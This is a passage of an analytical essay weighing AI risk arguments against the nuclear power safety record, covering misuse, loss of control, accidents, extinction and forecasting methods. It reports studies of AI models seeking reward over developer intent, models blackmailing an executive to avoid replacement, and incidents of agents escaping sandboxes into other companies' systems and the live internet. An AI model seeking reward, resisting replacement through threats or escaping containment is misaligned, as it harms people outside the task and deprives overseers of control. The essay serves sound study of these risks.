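Outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are because the companies didn't name any algorithm. The government's statements also seem to conflict. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency issued a notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat", and that on the same day the agency and two other federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements may be true, since a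 flaw that takes years to exploit can still endanger secrets that must be kept for decades. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads the companies' statement as a strong sign that no collapse is imminent.

Cyber misuse has real precursors. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had attacked about thirty organisations, using Anthropic's Claude model for most of the work, and had broken into a few of them. But a company sees only the misuse on its own service, so such reports don't give an overall rate of misuse.

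Biology is much less clear. In *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues asked models and virologists about practical laboratory problems. The virologists averaged 22 percent, even though they could use the internet and answered questions in their own fields. OpenAI's o3 scored 44 percent. Bengio and colleagues also note that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

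A high test score, like the permitted radiation dose in Gofman and Tamplin's calculation, shows what could happen rather than what does. The research group Active Site came closer to measuring the real effect in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 novices for eight weeks of laboratory tasks related to making viruses and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it. Today's models are also much better than the ones tested.

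Forecasting misuse also requires predicting what attackers want and how quickly defenders respond. Taylor's warning about nuclear terrorism, for example, was technically sound but has not come true. Cyber and biological attacks differ in how many safeguards have to fail. One unpatched flaw can be enough to break into a computer system, while deliberately causing a pandemic would require a group with the intent, a working laboratory, a model that doesn't refuse to help, a pathogen that spreads well and a weak public health response. Most of these conditions have separate causes.

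### Loss of control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, put this argument as starkly as anyone in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025):

1. Developers do not write a model's aims. They train it until it performs well, and they can't read its aims off from the result.
2. The aims that training produces will differ from the intended ones.
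3. A system far more capable than people would benefit, whatever its aims, from gathering resources and preventing people from correcting it.
4. People could not stop such a system and would get no second attempt.
5. If anyone builds one with present methods, everyone will therefore die.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that intelligence is different from power, and that a system has only the access people give it. They expect organisations to demand a good record on minor tasks before handing over important ones. They consider the extreme scenario speculative.

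Researchers can now test whether training produces unintended aims. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for one such aim, which they call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model does whatever it believes its grader rewards, even if its users or developers want something else. As Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains, this is hard to detect because such a model behaves perfectly whenever the grader rewards the right thing. The experiment separated the two motives:

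1. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training.
2. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. One copy's documents implied that the grader preferred a certain style of Python code and that the developers preferred another. The other copy's documents implied the reverse.
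3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and measured how often each copy used the first style.
4. They subtracted one rate from the other to get the "grader gap".

Suppose the copy whose grader supposedly likes the first style uses it in 80 percent of its programs, and the other copy uses it in 30 percent. The grader gap is then 50 points. A model that followed its developers would have a negative gap.

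The gap grew from the early to the late stages of training. When the researchers set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the gap stayed near zero, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone. Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In one task, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool and then could not finish the work without it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task, much more than it did for the early version.

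They checked the method on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had deliberately trained to cheat its grader. The gap averaged 86 points for the cheating model and 33 for the original. It changed much less in a second model that had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

These results come from one training run at one company, and most of them concern a harmless choice of coding style. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that the effect did not replicate on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. That study was one person's course project, and Olmo's training may have been too different to produce the effect. Still, it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning makes models seek reward.

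Other researchers are studying why an unwanted trait might spread during training even if the grader never rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in how common a trait is after one round of selection:

Δ*z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, *w* is how strongly selection favours the answer, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. Suppose half of a model's answers sound confident, and 60 percent of those are correct, compared with 40 percent of the rest. If selection keeps only correct answers, whether or not they sound confident, the covariance is 0.30 − 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.05 and the average is 0.50, so the share of confident answers rises by 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.10, from 50 to 60 percent. In a simple simulation, traits became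 more common if they went along with good answers and rarer if they went along with bad ones, although the reward never depended on the trait.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, offers a broader framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. If this is right, reward seeking should become more common as developers train models on more kinds of task.

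Some experiments have also tested whether models resist correction. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, placed 16 models in a fictional company. Each model could read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96 percent of trials. In another version, the researchers asked Claude to consider whether the situation was real. Claude made the threat in 55 percent of the trials in which it decided the situation was real, and in under 7 percent of those in which it decided it was being tested. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, and the models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

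Some experiments support the argument's steps from unintended aims to unwanted actions, though the evidence is patchy. No experiment shows that a system could defeat all human efforts to stop it.

Exposure is also poorly measured. For this argument, the nearest equivalent to a radiation dose is how often models in ordinary use act on unintended aims, and how much access they have when they do. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that an internal monitor detected awareness of the grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for one Claude model. But a model can be aware of its grader and still behave well, and the figure describes training rather than ordinary use.

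### Agents outside their limits

Developers test risky abilities in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards when the models escaped the sandbox and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI, nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that this was still the most severe event the company had seen.

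eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence of how well Astra could hack. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) adds that the company moved resources towards safety.

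A month later, another agent, which was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and paused training, evaluation and most tool use for its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

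Other agents went beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes one that took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The commission said the agents had accessed only public information.

These events count against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's reply. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so the usual decision about whether to rely on them had not come up. Nobody had come to trust them in minor tasks and then given them more power. But OpenAI noticed, stopped the work and changed its controls, which is roughly how Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to respond.

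The Hugging Face break-in resembles a nuclear precursor because several further failures could have made it much worse. But nobody has published the equivalent of an event tree, with a probability for each of those failures. The number of incidents is also uncertain. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Readers can't turn that number into a rate without knowing how many tasks the agents had carried out or how trivial most of the incidents were.

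Even a rough count of incidents, though, limits how likely each one could have been to lead to a catastrophe. Suppose there were 30,000 incidents and none led to a catastrophe. If each had carried a one in 10,000 chance, the chance of no catastrophe would have been only about 5 percent (*e*⁻³). The average chance per incident was therefore probably lower than one in 10,000. But it could still have been one in 100,000, and it may rise as models become more capable.

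### Accidents in systems that depend on AI

AI can also do harm without any hostile user or unintended aim. Bengio and colleagues warn that agents make failures more dangerous because they act on their own, which leaves people less time to step in. Perrow's theory of normal accidents turns this into a broader argument:

1. Organisations connect AI agents to software, networks and one another in ways that nobody fully understands.
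2. The agents act faster than people can check them.
3. In systems like this, small failures sooner or later combine into large ones.
4. Some combination will therefore cause a catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor see accidents as a problem that ordinary safety engineering and regulation should deal with. They argue that companies have strong reasons to prevent accidents, and cite self-driving cars, where the developers with poor safety records mostly failed. The Berkeley researchers' reply to Perrow, that some organisations run complex, fast systems with few failures, also applies here.

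The mechanism is the best established of the three, because software often fails and AI models make mistakes. The September incident at OpenAI shows how a safeguard can fail. In its safety case, a written argument that the training was safe, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. Analysts of nuclear plants made similar mistakes when they left out a path to core damage or assumed that a plant matched its design.

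OpenAI has since changed its procedures. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports that its most advanced models no longer have internet access during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, adds that the company's strongest models continually test the containment, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An agent can do a great deal in 35 seconds, and somebody has to notice a problem before giving the order, so detecting problems quickly probably matters more than stopping the job quickly.

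A single flaw can make several safeguards fail at once. Suppose ten hospitals each use an AI system that fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, all ten will fail on the same day about once in 10^30 days. If all ten use the same model and a flaw in it causes the failures, they will fail together once in 1,000 days. General Electric wrongly assumed independence when it multiplied the failure rates of a reactor's subsystems. The size of the danger depends on how many essential services rely on the same few models, which somebody would also have to measure.

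Precursors to an AI catastrophe are common but have been mild, and none of the incidents at OpenAI is known to have injured anyone. The forecast also depends on how operators respond to such incidents, as it did for reactors after Three Mile Island. AI companies have far more incidents to learn from than plant owners had, but they change their systems much faster, so a lesson from one model may not apply to the next.

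### Do developers' warnings count as concessions?

AI companies would lose money if governments restricted their products, so their warnings look like admissions against their own interest. OpenAI supports international work on deciding when development "should slow or stop" and quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who has called for "extreme caution". The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown, according to Condon.

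Some critics think alarm about AI serves AI companies' interests. James Lewis argues in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* that companies and commentators have learned to use people's taste for apocalypse to gain attention. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, quote a similar charge from the AI investor Marc Andreessen. He calls some pessimists "self-interested opportunists", meaning chief executives who would profit if regulation protected them from new competitors. Fisher and Severini add that the belief that AI will transform society creates pressure to develop it first, so a warning about its power can also be a reason to invest.

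This charge has some merit when applied to general warnings. When a company announces that its model can break into well-protected systems, it is also telling customers how capable the model is. The same is true of the cryptography statement.

The charge is much weaker against specific admissions of failure. A company gains little by reporting that its models broke into another firm's systems or that its safety case rested on a false assumption, and pausing its best models for 11 days costs money. Few companies would advertise what OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* concedes, that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

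AI companies sometimes try to calm fears as well. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and US officials worked together in December to ease fears about encryption, after a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. The companies' reassurances need checking too, as the AEC's did.

People who warn about AI have made concessions too. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that models increasingly act to score well in training and tests, for example by writing a program that passes its tests but doesn't otherwise work. It then describes how such motives could lead to humans losing power, but calls this part "inherently speculative". Redwood's researchers work on preventing that outcome, so their doubt deserves about as much weight as Tamplin's doubts about Sternglass.

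### From failure to extinction

The experiments and incidents support the claim that AI systems will sometimes act against their makers' intentions, escape controls and help attackers. For Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion of human extinction to follow, a system would also have to become far more capable than people at nearly everything that matters in a conflict, pursue aims incompatible with human survival, and overcome every attempt to stop it. No experiment has established those steps, and no incident has come close to including them all.

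Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly answer that if the first complete failure kills everyone, the record can only ever contain minor failures. The absence of larger ones is therefore weak evidence against their argument, just as 40 years without a leak is weak evidence that a waste repository will last for 100,000. But it isn't evidence for their argument either, so their case has to rest on the mechanism they describe, and its later steps are the least tested.

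Misuse and accidents are even weaker grounds for expecting extinction. A cyberattack or a failure of shared software could kill many people by cutting off power or medical care, but most of humanity would survive. An engineered pandemic could more plausibly cause extinction, though it would have to reach isolated populations as well as cities. Misuse and accidents are worth taking seriously even if they wouldn't cause extinction.

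Concessions by AI researchers do little to help us judge these arguments. In May 2023 many leading researchers signed a short statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that warned of extinction from AI. Like the AEC with WASH-740's worst case, the signatories conceded only that such an outcome is possible. Fisher and Severini point out that experts disagree even about whether AI will transform society, and attribute this mostly to the experts' different views of how technology develops over the long run. Further experiments on today's models may not settle that disagreement.

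Lewis thinks the whole idea is "nonsense" and lists earlier alarms about famine, overpopulation and oil. His list contains only alarms he considers false, so it can't show how often alarms are false. One of his examples is doubtful. He faults a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, because Covid-19 killed 7 million. That figure counts only officially reported deaths, while the World Health Organization estimates about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. The warning was right about the hazard and, by that measure, not far off about its size. Lewis accepts that nuclear war once threatened human existence, so he can't rule out extinction just because the cause would be a technology.

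Critics can object that extinction would need every safeguard to fail, which is a good objection if the safeguards fail for separate reasons, as in Sandia's worst cases. It is weaker if one capable system is working to defeat them all, because its ability is then a common cause of the failures. The models that reached Hugging Face, for example, got past defences at two organisations. But people who noticed a system doing this would respond, as OpenAI did, so anyone forecasting extinction also has to assume that their response would fail.

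The first three columns below show scores for the claim that each kind of danger will cause serious failures, and the last shows scores for the claim that AI will cause human extinction. "Partly" appears under loss of control because unintended aims can form in training regardless of what outsiders do, but the harm still depends on how much access people give the system and how they react.

| Feature | Misuse | Loss of control | Accidents | Human extinction |
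|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established mechanism | Cyber: yes. Biology: partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Measured exposure | Cyber: no. Biology: one inconclusive trial | No | No | No |
| Counted precursors | Cyber: some, but no rate. Biology: no | Some, but no rate | Some, but no rate | No |
| Concession by opposing interests | Yes, about cyber ability | Yes, about failed containment | Yes, about failed safeguards | Only that it is possible |
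| Independent of others' responses | No | Partly | No | No |
| No need for every safeguard to fail | Cyber: yes. Biology: no | Partly | Yes | Unclear |

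## How far does the nuclear record carry over to forecasts of AI risk?

The six features can help rank the arguments about AI, but they don't give a probability. People who want one often take it from the record of earlier warnings or of an earlier technology. The reactor record is more useful for learning how to estimate the chance of a rare accident than for getting a probability for AI.

### What people take from the past

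In *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, the science journalist Ronald Bailey (2023) argues that people should be skeptical of fears about AI because past doomsayers were usually wrong. He gives four examples. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell said the odds were about three to one against humanity surviving the century. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s. In 1970 S. Dillon Ripley of the Smithsonian Institution predicted that 75 percent of animal species would be extinct by 2000. In 2002 the geologist Colin Campbell expected oil production to peak around 2022, followed by war, starvation and "possibly even" human extinction.

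Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies that such a list is useful only if someone has shown that false panics are more common than true warnings that people ignored. Nobody has shown this convincingly, and the three reviews of false alarms compared earlier disagree widely.

Bailey's examples also differ in strength. Ehrlich and Ripley each gave a number and a date, and they were wrong. Campbell mentioned extinction only as a possibility. Russell's odds gave humanity a 25 percent chance of surviving, while an optimist who put the risk at 1 percent would have given it a 99 percent chance. Survival was about four times as likely on the optimist's forecast, so it is real but not overwhelming evidence for the optimist. The list also could not have included a correct warning of extinction, because nobody would have survived to compile it.

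Scholars who compare AI with nuclear technology mostly look for policy ideas rather than forecasts. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. The works cover the early years of the bomb, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and safety regulation within countries. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. For example, many writers who considered an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA concluded from the comparison that inspectors could not track software as they track uranium.

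If two technologies fail in different ways, a forecaster can't infer much about one from the accident rate of the other. Lessons about organisations probably carry over better, because some organisational failures don't depend on the technology. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, compare reactor meltdowns with loss of control over AI. They cite research finding that Japan's nuclear governance before Fukushima encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, and they worry that AI companies could do the same with models used only internally.

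### Choosing a base rate

Forecasters often begin with a reference class, a set of similar past events, and check how often the outcome occurred. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected several such classes for superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. Depending on how he combined them, the estimated chance of human extinction from AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

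| Reference class | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that died out after a more intelligent one appeared | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Other proposed causes of human extinction, such as asteroids | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Existing AI systems | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Consumer products with serious defects | almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |

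The data contribute little to the estimates for inventions. No invention has caused human extinction, so the raw rate is zero. Freitas-Groff avoids an estimate of zero by starting from a standard statistical assumption, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinction, the estimate is 0.5 / (*n* + 1), which is 0.6 percent for a list of 80 inventions and about 6 percent for a list of seven. An equally standard starting assumption, that all rates are equally likely, gives 1 / (*n* + 2), which doubles the estimate for 80 inventions. The result depends on who draws up the list and which starting assumption they choose, as Freitas-Groff acknowledges.

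Critics call the resulting argument "reference class tennis", because each side can keep choosing a reference class that suits it. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander gives a deliberately extreme example, in which several early human species gave rise to more intelligent successors that wiped them out, so the base rate is about 100 percent. He argues that the choice of class needs its own justification. Freitas-Groff accepts part of this but thinks comparing classes still helps, since it shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. For example, anyone who expects extinction is probably thinking of what humans did to other animals.

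The top of his range is about 1,700 times the bottom, while disagreements about what to count changed the rate of core melts by a factor of less than three. The estimate also depends on which outcome is being forecast. Freitas-Groff's classes give estimates of between 5 and 60 percent for the share of humanity's resources that AI would end up controlling, far above the chance of extinction.

### Which way the differences push

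Reactors obey well-understood physics, change slowly and are easy to count. AI developers replace their models within months, so AI incident rates go out of date quickly. Old rates could be too high, because a company can fix a flaw in software faster than a utility can refit a plant, or too low, because a new model may get past a barrier that stopped the last one. This faster change mostly widens the range of a forecast. For dangers that depend on the models' skill, such as hacking, it also raises the estimate, because that skill keeps growing.

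People survived every reactor accident and could learn from it. Rick Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, adds that the risks of most technologies have grown with the amount people build. Someone who worries about nuclear waste probably thinks two plants are about twice as bad as one. But a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, and then a safety record as good as nuclear power's would not be good enough. This raises the estimate for the worst outcomes, but not for ordinary accidents, whose survivors can learn from them as plant owners did after Three Mile Island.

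Korzekwa also points out that it soon becomes obvious when someone is building a nuclear plant, while a data centre training an AI model may look just like one updating a search engine. Anyone who misses AI systems will probably miss their failures too, so counts of AI failures are likely to be too low.

Many warnings about AI come from the people building it, whereas the AEC and the reactor industry mostly offered reassurance. Warnings from builders are a reason to raise estimates of AI risk, especially when they report that a specific safeguard failed. But people who expect AI to be enormously powerful are more likely to work on it, so their agreement about its general dangers is weaker evidence than it seems.

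The most important difference may be that an AI system, unlike a reactor core, could look for a way around its containment. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, compare assessing modern AI to assessing a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. Such a system can find ways to fail that no analyst anticipated. It might also behave well in a test because it recognises the test. Both possibilities raise the estimated risk, especially where the forecast relies on several safeguards in a row.

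### Adapting the engineers' method

Wisakanto and colleagues keep the central idea of nuclear risk assessment, which is to trace chains of events from cause to harm. They can't use component failure rates, because nobody can divide a neural network into parts and look up how often each one breaks. Instead, assessors examine the system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forwards from these features and backwards from possible harms. For each path, they choose a likelihood range, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and record their assumptions.

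Giving a band is more honest than stating a rate to three digits, as in a manufacturer's core damage estimate. But an assessor with no evidence about a step can choose the wrong band as easily as the wrong number.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) listed weaknesses in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* after a workshop with 22 experts. One is that most current risk models treat the steps of an attack as independent. If an attack has five independent steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, the whole attack has about a 3 percent chance. But an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. If one skill decides all five steps, the chance could be as high as 50 percent, 16 times as high. Estimating the links between steps is laborious because five steps have 10 pairs and ten steps have 45.

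Most of the models also describe a single moment, although attackers and defenders keep reacting to each other. Analysts can model only some of the ways things could go wrong, a problem Rasmussen's team also had with nuclear reactors, which are far simpler than AI systems. Many participants therefore thought that current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk.

Checking the risk models is harder still. The catastrophes they describe have not happened, and companies and researchers have documented few of the near misses well. Modellers therefore ask experts for estimates, and some have begun asking AI models to simulate the experts. This costs little, but Jackson and colleagues note that it is circular to use AI to judge how dangerous AI is. They favour building several risk models on different assumptions. Two such models may give different estimates of the total damage but still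 show that the same safeguard would prevent the most, which is enough to act on.

### How good are the forecasters?

The best test of expert judgement so far comes from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its 169 participants were a mix of specialists and "superforecasters", who have excellent records on shorter-term questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known.

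The superforecasters and the specialists both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and the specialists 8.6 percent. Across four AI questions, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7 percent, and the specialists 24.6 percent. Both groups expected too much from climate technology. The median specialist forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes.

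Over all the questions, the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individually, they did no better than a rule that assumed no change or one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy a great deal. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risks, so we can't use it to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to trust.

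Forecasters in the 1970s expected far too many reactors, which inflated their predictions of harm. Forecasters who underestimate AI's progress could, by contrast, predict too little harm, but only if they are otherwise right about how much harm a capable system does.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel about once a month. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows how quickly forecasts can become outdated. The panel predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, the testing group METR reported that a new Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

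In a later survey, from May and June, the panel estimated the chance of serious harm. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do 100 billion dollars of damage. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were much lower, and they depended on how fast AI advances before 2030:

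| Global AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports forecasts from 272 experts that seem much gloomier. It divides AI risk into 24 areas, and in 18 of them the experts saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nothing changes. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85 percent. The institute's panel gave its smaller event only about a 16 percent chance by 2031.

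The two results may be closer than they look. The 18 risks surely overlap, and some, such as unemployment and environmental harm, would build up gradually rather than count as an event. The study's examples of catastrophic harm also differ greatly, from more than a million deaths to a loss of more than 100 billion dollars. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that the wording of such surveys can change the answers substantially, and that experts have no track record of predicting human-level AI.

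### Are the probabilities any use?

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton critics of AI doom, think governments should ignore probabilities of extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways:

- **By counting past cases.** AI extinction has no close precedent, and the fate of other species says nothing about whether people will build superhuman AI or lose control of it.
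- **By calculating from a theory.** Astronomers can do this for asteroids, because they know how the frequency of impacts falls with size. Nobody has a comparable theory of technology and politics.
- **By judgement.** In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent. Their written reasons were mostly speculation.

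A good track record doesn't solve the problem, they add, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes forecasters for exaggerating tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who are perfect except that one never gives a probability below 1 percent. Telling them apart on questions of every kind would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule, and about a trillion with another.

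That calculation mixes rare events with common ones. A test of only rare events would work much faster. If someone gives 300 unrelated events a 1 percent chance each and none of them happens, the forecasts were probably too high, because if they had been right, there would have been only a 5 percent chance of that result (0.99^300). Nobody could run this test on extinctions, because there aren't 300 possible ones to forecast, but it should be possible to run it on 300 smaller failures.

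Molly Hickman replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which raises the question of how much. Changes in a forecast are also easier to see in numbers than in words. On Metaculus, the forecasting site where Hickman worked, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. Hickman thinks forecasting extinction is useful mainly for identifying the events that would come before it.

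The nuclear record supports skepticism about estimates of overall AI risk, but it also suggests that narrower forecasts can be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should base a law on the difference between a 0.4 percent and a 3 percent chance of extinction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its confidence in the 1975 estimates of overall risk for similar reasons. But analysts then got useful estimates of core damage by counting smaller failures, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of more ordinary milestones. Their argument also can't show that the risk is small. One of their readers pointed out that if the risk is so uncertain, governments should want policies that work well whether it turns out to be high or negligible.

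### A worked example with invented numbers

Every number in this example of a precursor estimate for AI is made up to show how the method would work.

Suppose that AI companies ran 100 million agent tasks last year. Agents escaped their sandboxes 40 times, but the companies reported only 20 of these escapes. None of the 40 led to a serious accident, defined here as one that costs more than a billion dollars. Next year the companies will run 500 million tasks.

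1. The escape rate was 40 / 100 million, or 0.4 per million tasks.
2. At that rate, next year will bring 0.4 × 500 = 200 escapes.
3. An escape becomes a serious accident only if the monitoring system misses it (1 in 10), the staff stop it too late (1 in 10) and outside defences fail (1 in 20). If these failures are independent, the chance is 1 in 2,000.
4. The expected number of serious accidents is 200 / 2,000 = 0.1, so the chance of at least one is 1 − *e*^(−0.1), or about 10 percent.

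Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

| Invented assumption | Expected serious accidents next year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.1 | 10% |
| Companies run ten times as many tasks | 1 | 63% |
| Companies had reported one escape in ten, not one in two | 0.5 | 39% |
| Once monitoring misses an escape, each of the other two safeguards fails half the time | 5 | 99% |
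| Better sandboxes prevent 85 percent of escapes | 0.015 | 1.5% |

The assumption that safeguards fail independently matters most. It is also the one that a capable AI system is most likely to break.

Last year's clean record makes some combinations of assumptions unlikely. If safeguards fail together as in the fourth row, each escape has a 1 in 40 chance of causing a serious accident. The 40 escapes would then have caused one accident on average, with a 37 percent chance of none, so the record doesn't rule out this failure rate. But if there were really 200 escapes, they would have caused five accidents on average, with a less than 1 percent chance of none. It is therefore unlikely that safeguards fail together this often and that there were also 200 escapes.

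Unreported incidents thus mean that escapes are more common, but also that more escapes ended harmlessly. Unreported incidents raise the risk estimate only if the forecaster has separate evidence, such as test results, of how often the safeguards fail.

The estimate would still be better than one based on accidents alone. With no accidents in 100 million tasks, the usual 95 percent upper limit on the accident rate is 3 per 100 million tasks, which would allow up to 15 serious accidents next year.

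To estimate the chance of extinction, the forecaster would also need to know what share of serious accidents grow into a global catastrophe. If that share is 1 in 1,000, the chance of extinction next year is about 1 in 10,000; if it is 1 in a million, the chance is about 1 in 10 million. No existing record of accidents could help anyone choose between these shares.

### Better ways to forecast

Only AI companies have the figures this example needs. They should publish each count of incidents with a denominator, such as the number of tasks the agents carried out, and say how much access the agents had. They should also decide in advance what counts as an incident, as one of the studies in Hatz's review recommends. Changes in definition made the trend in reactor precursors hard to read.

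Companies have good reasons to keep their failures private, since publishing them can lead to lawsuits and bad press. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested legal protection for those who report in good faith. They also wanted a neutral body to collect the reports. NASA does this for aviation because airlines hesitated to share data directly with their regulator. The new body could publish totals and give only a smaller group access to details that would help an attacker.

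Forecasters should estimate frequency and severity separately. The institute's panel did this, and its median expert thought a harmful event by 2050 was at least twelve times as likely as a global catastrophe. A single figure for "AI catastrophe" would have hidden this difference. With separate figures, forecasters can also learn from small accidents without assuming that they settle the debate about large ones.

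People who issue a warning should say what would count against it. The panel's forecast shows how this could work. Its experts gave a 62 percent chance of a harmful event by 2050 and, if one happens, an even chance that it comes by 2035. That implies a 31 percent chance by 2035. If 2035 passes without such an event, the chance for the remaining years should fall to 0.31 / 0.69, or 45 percent. Nine years without one would therefore weaken the forecast but not refute it, and it is better to agree on that in advance. People who offer reassurance should also say what would count against their view, for example by naming an incident that would change their minds.

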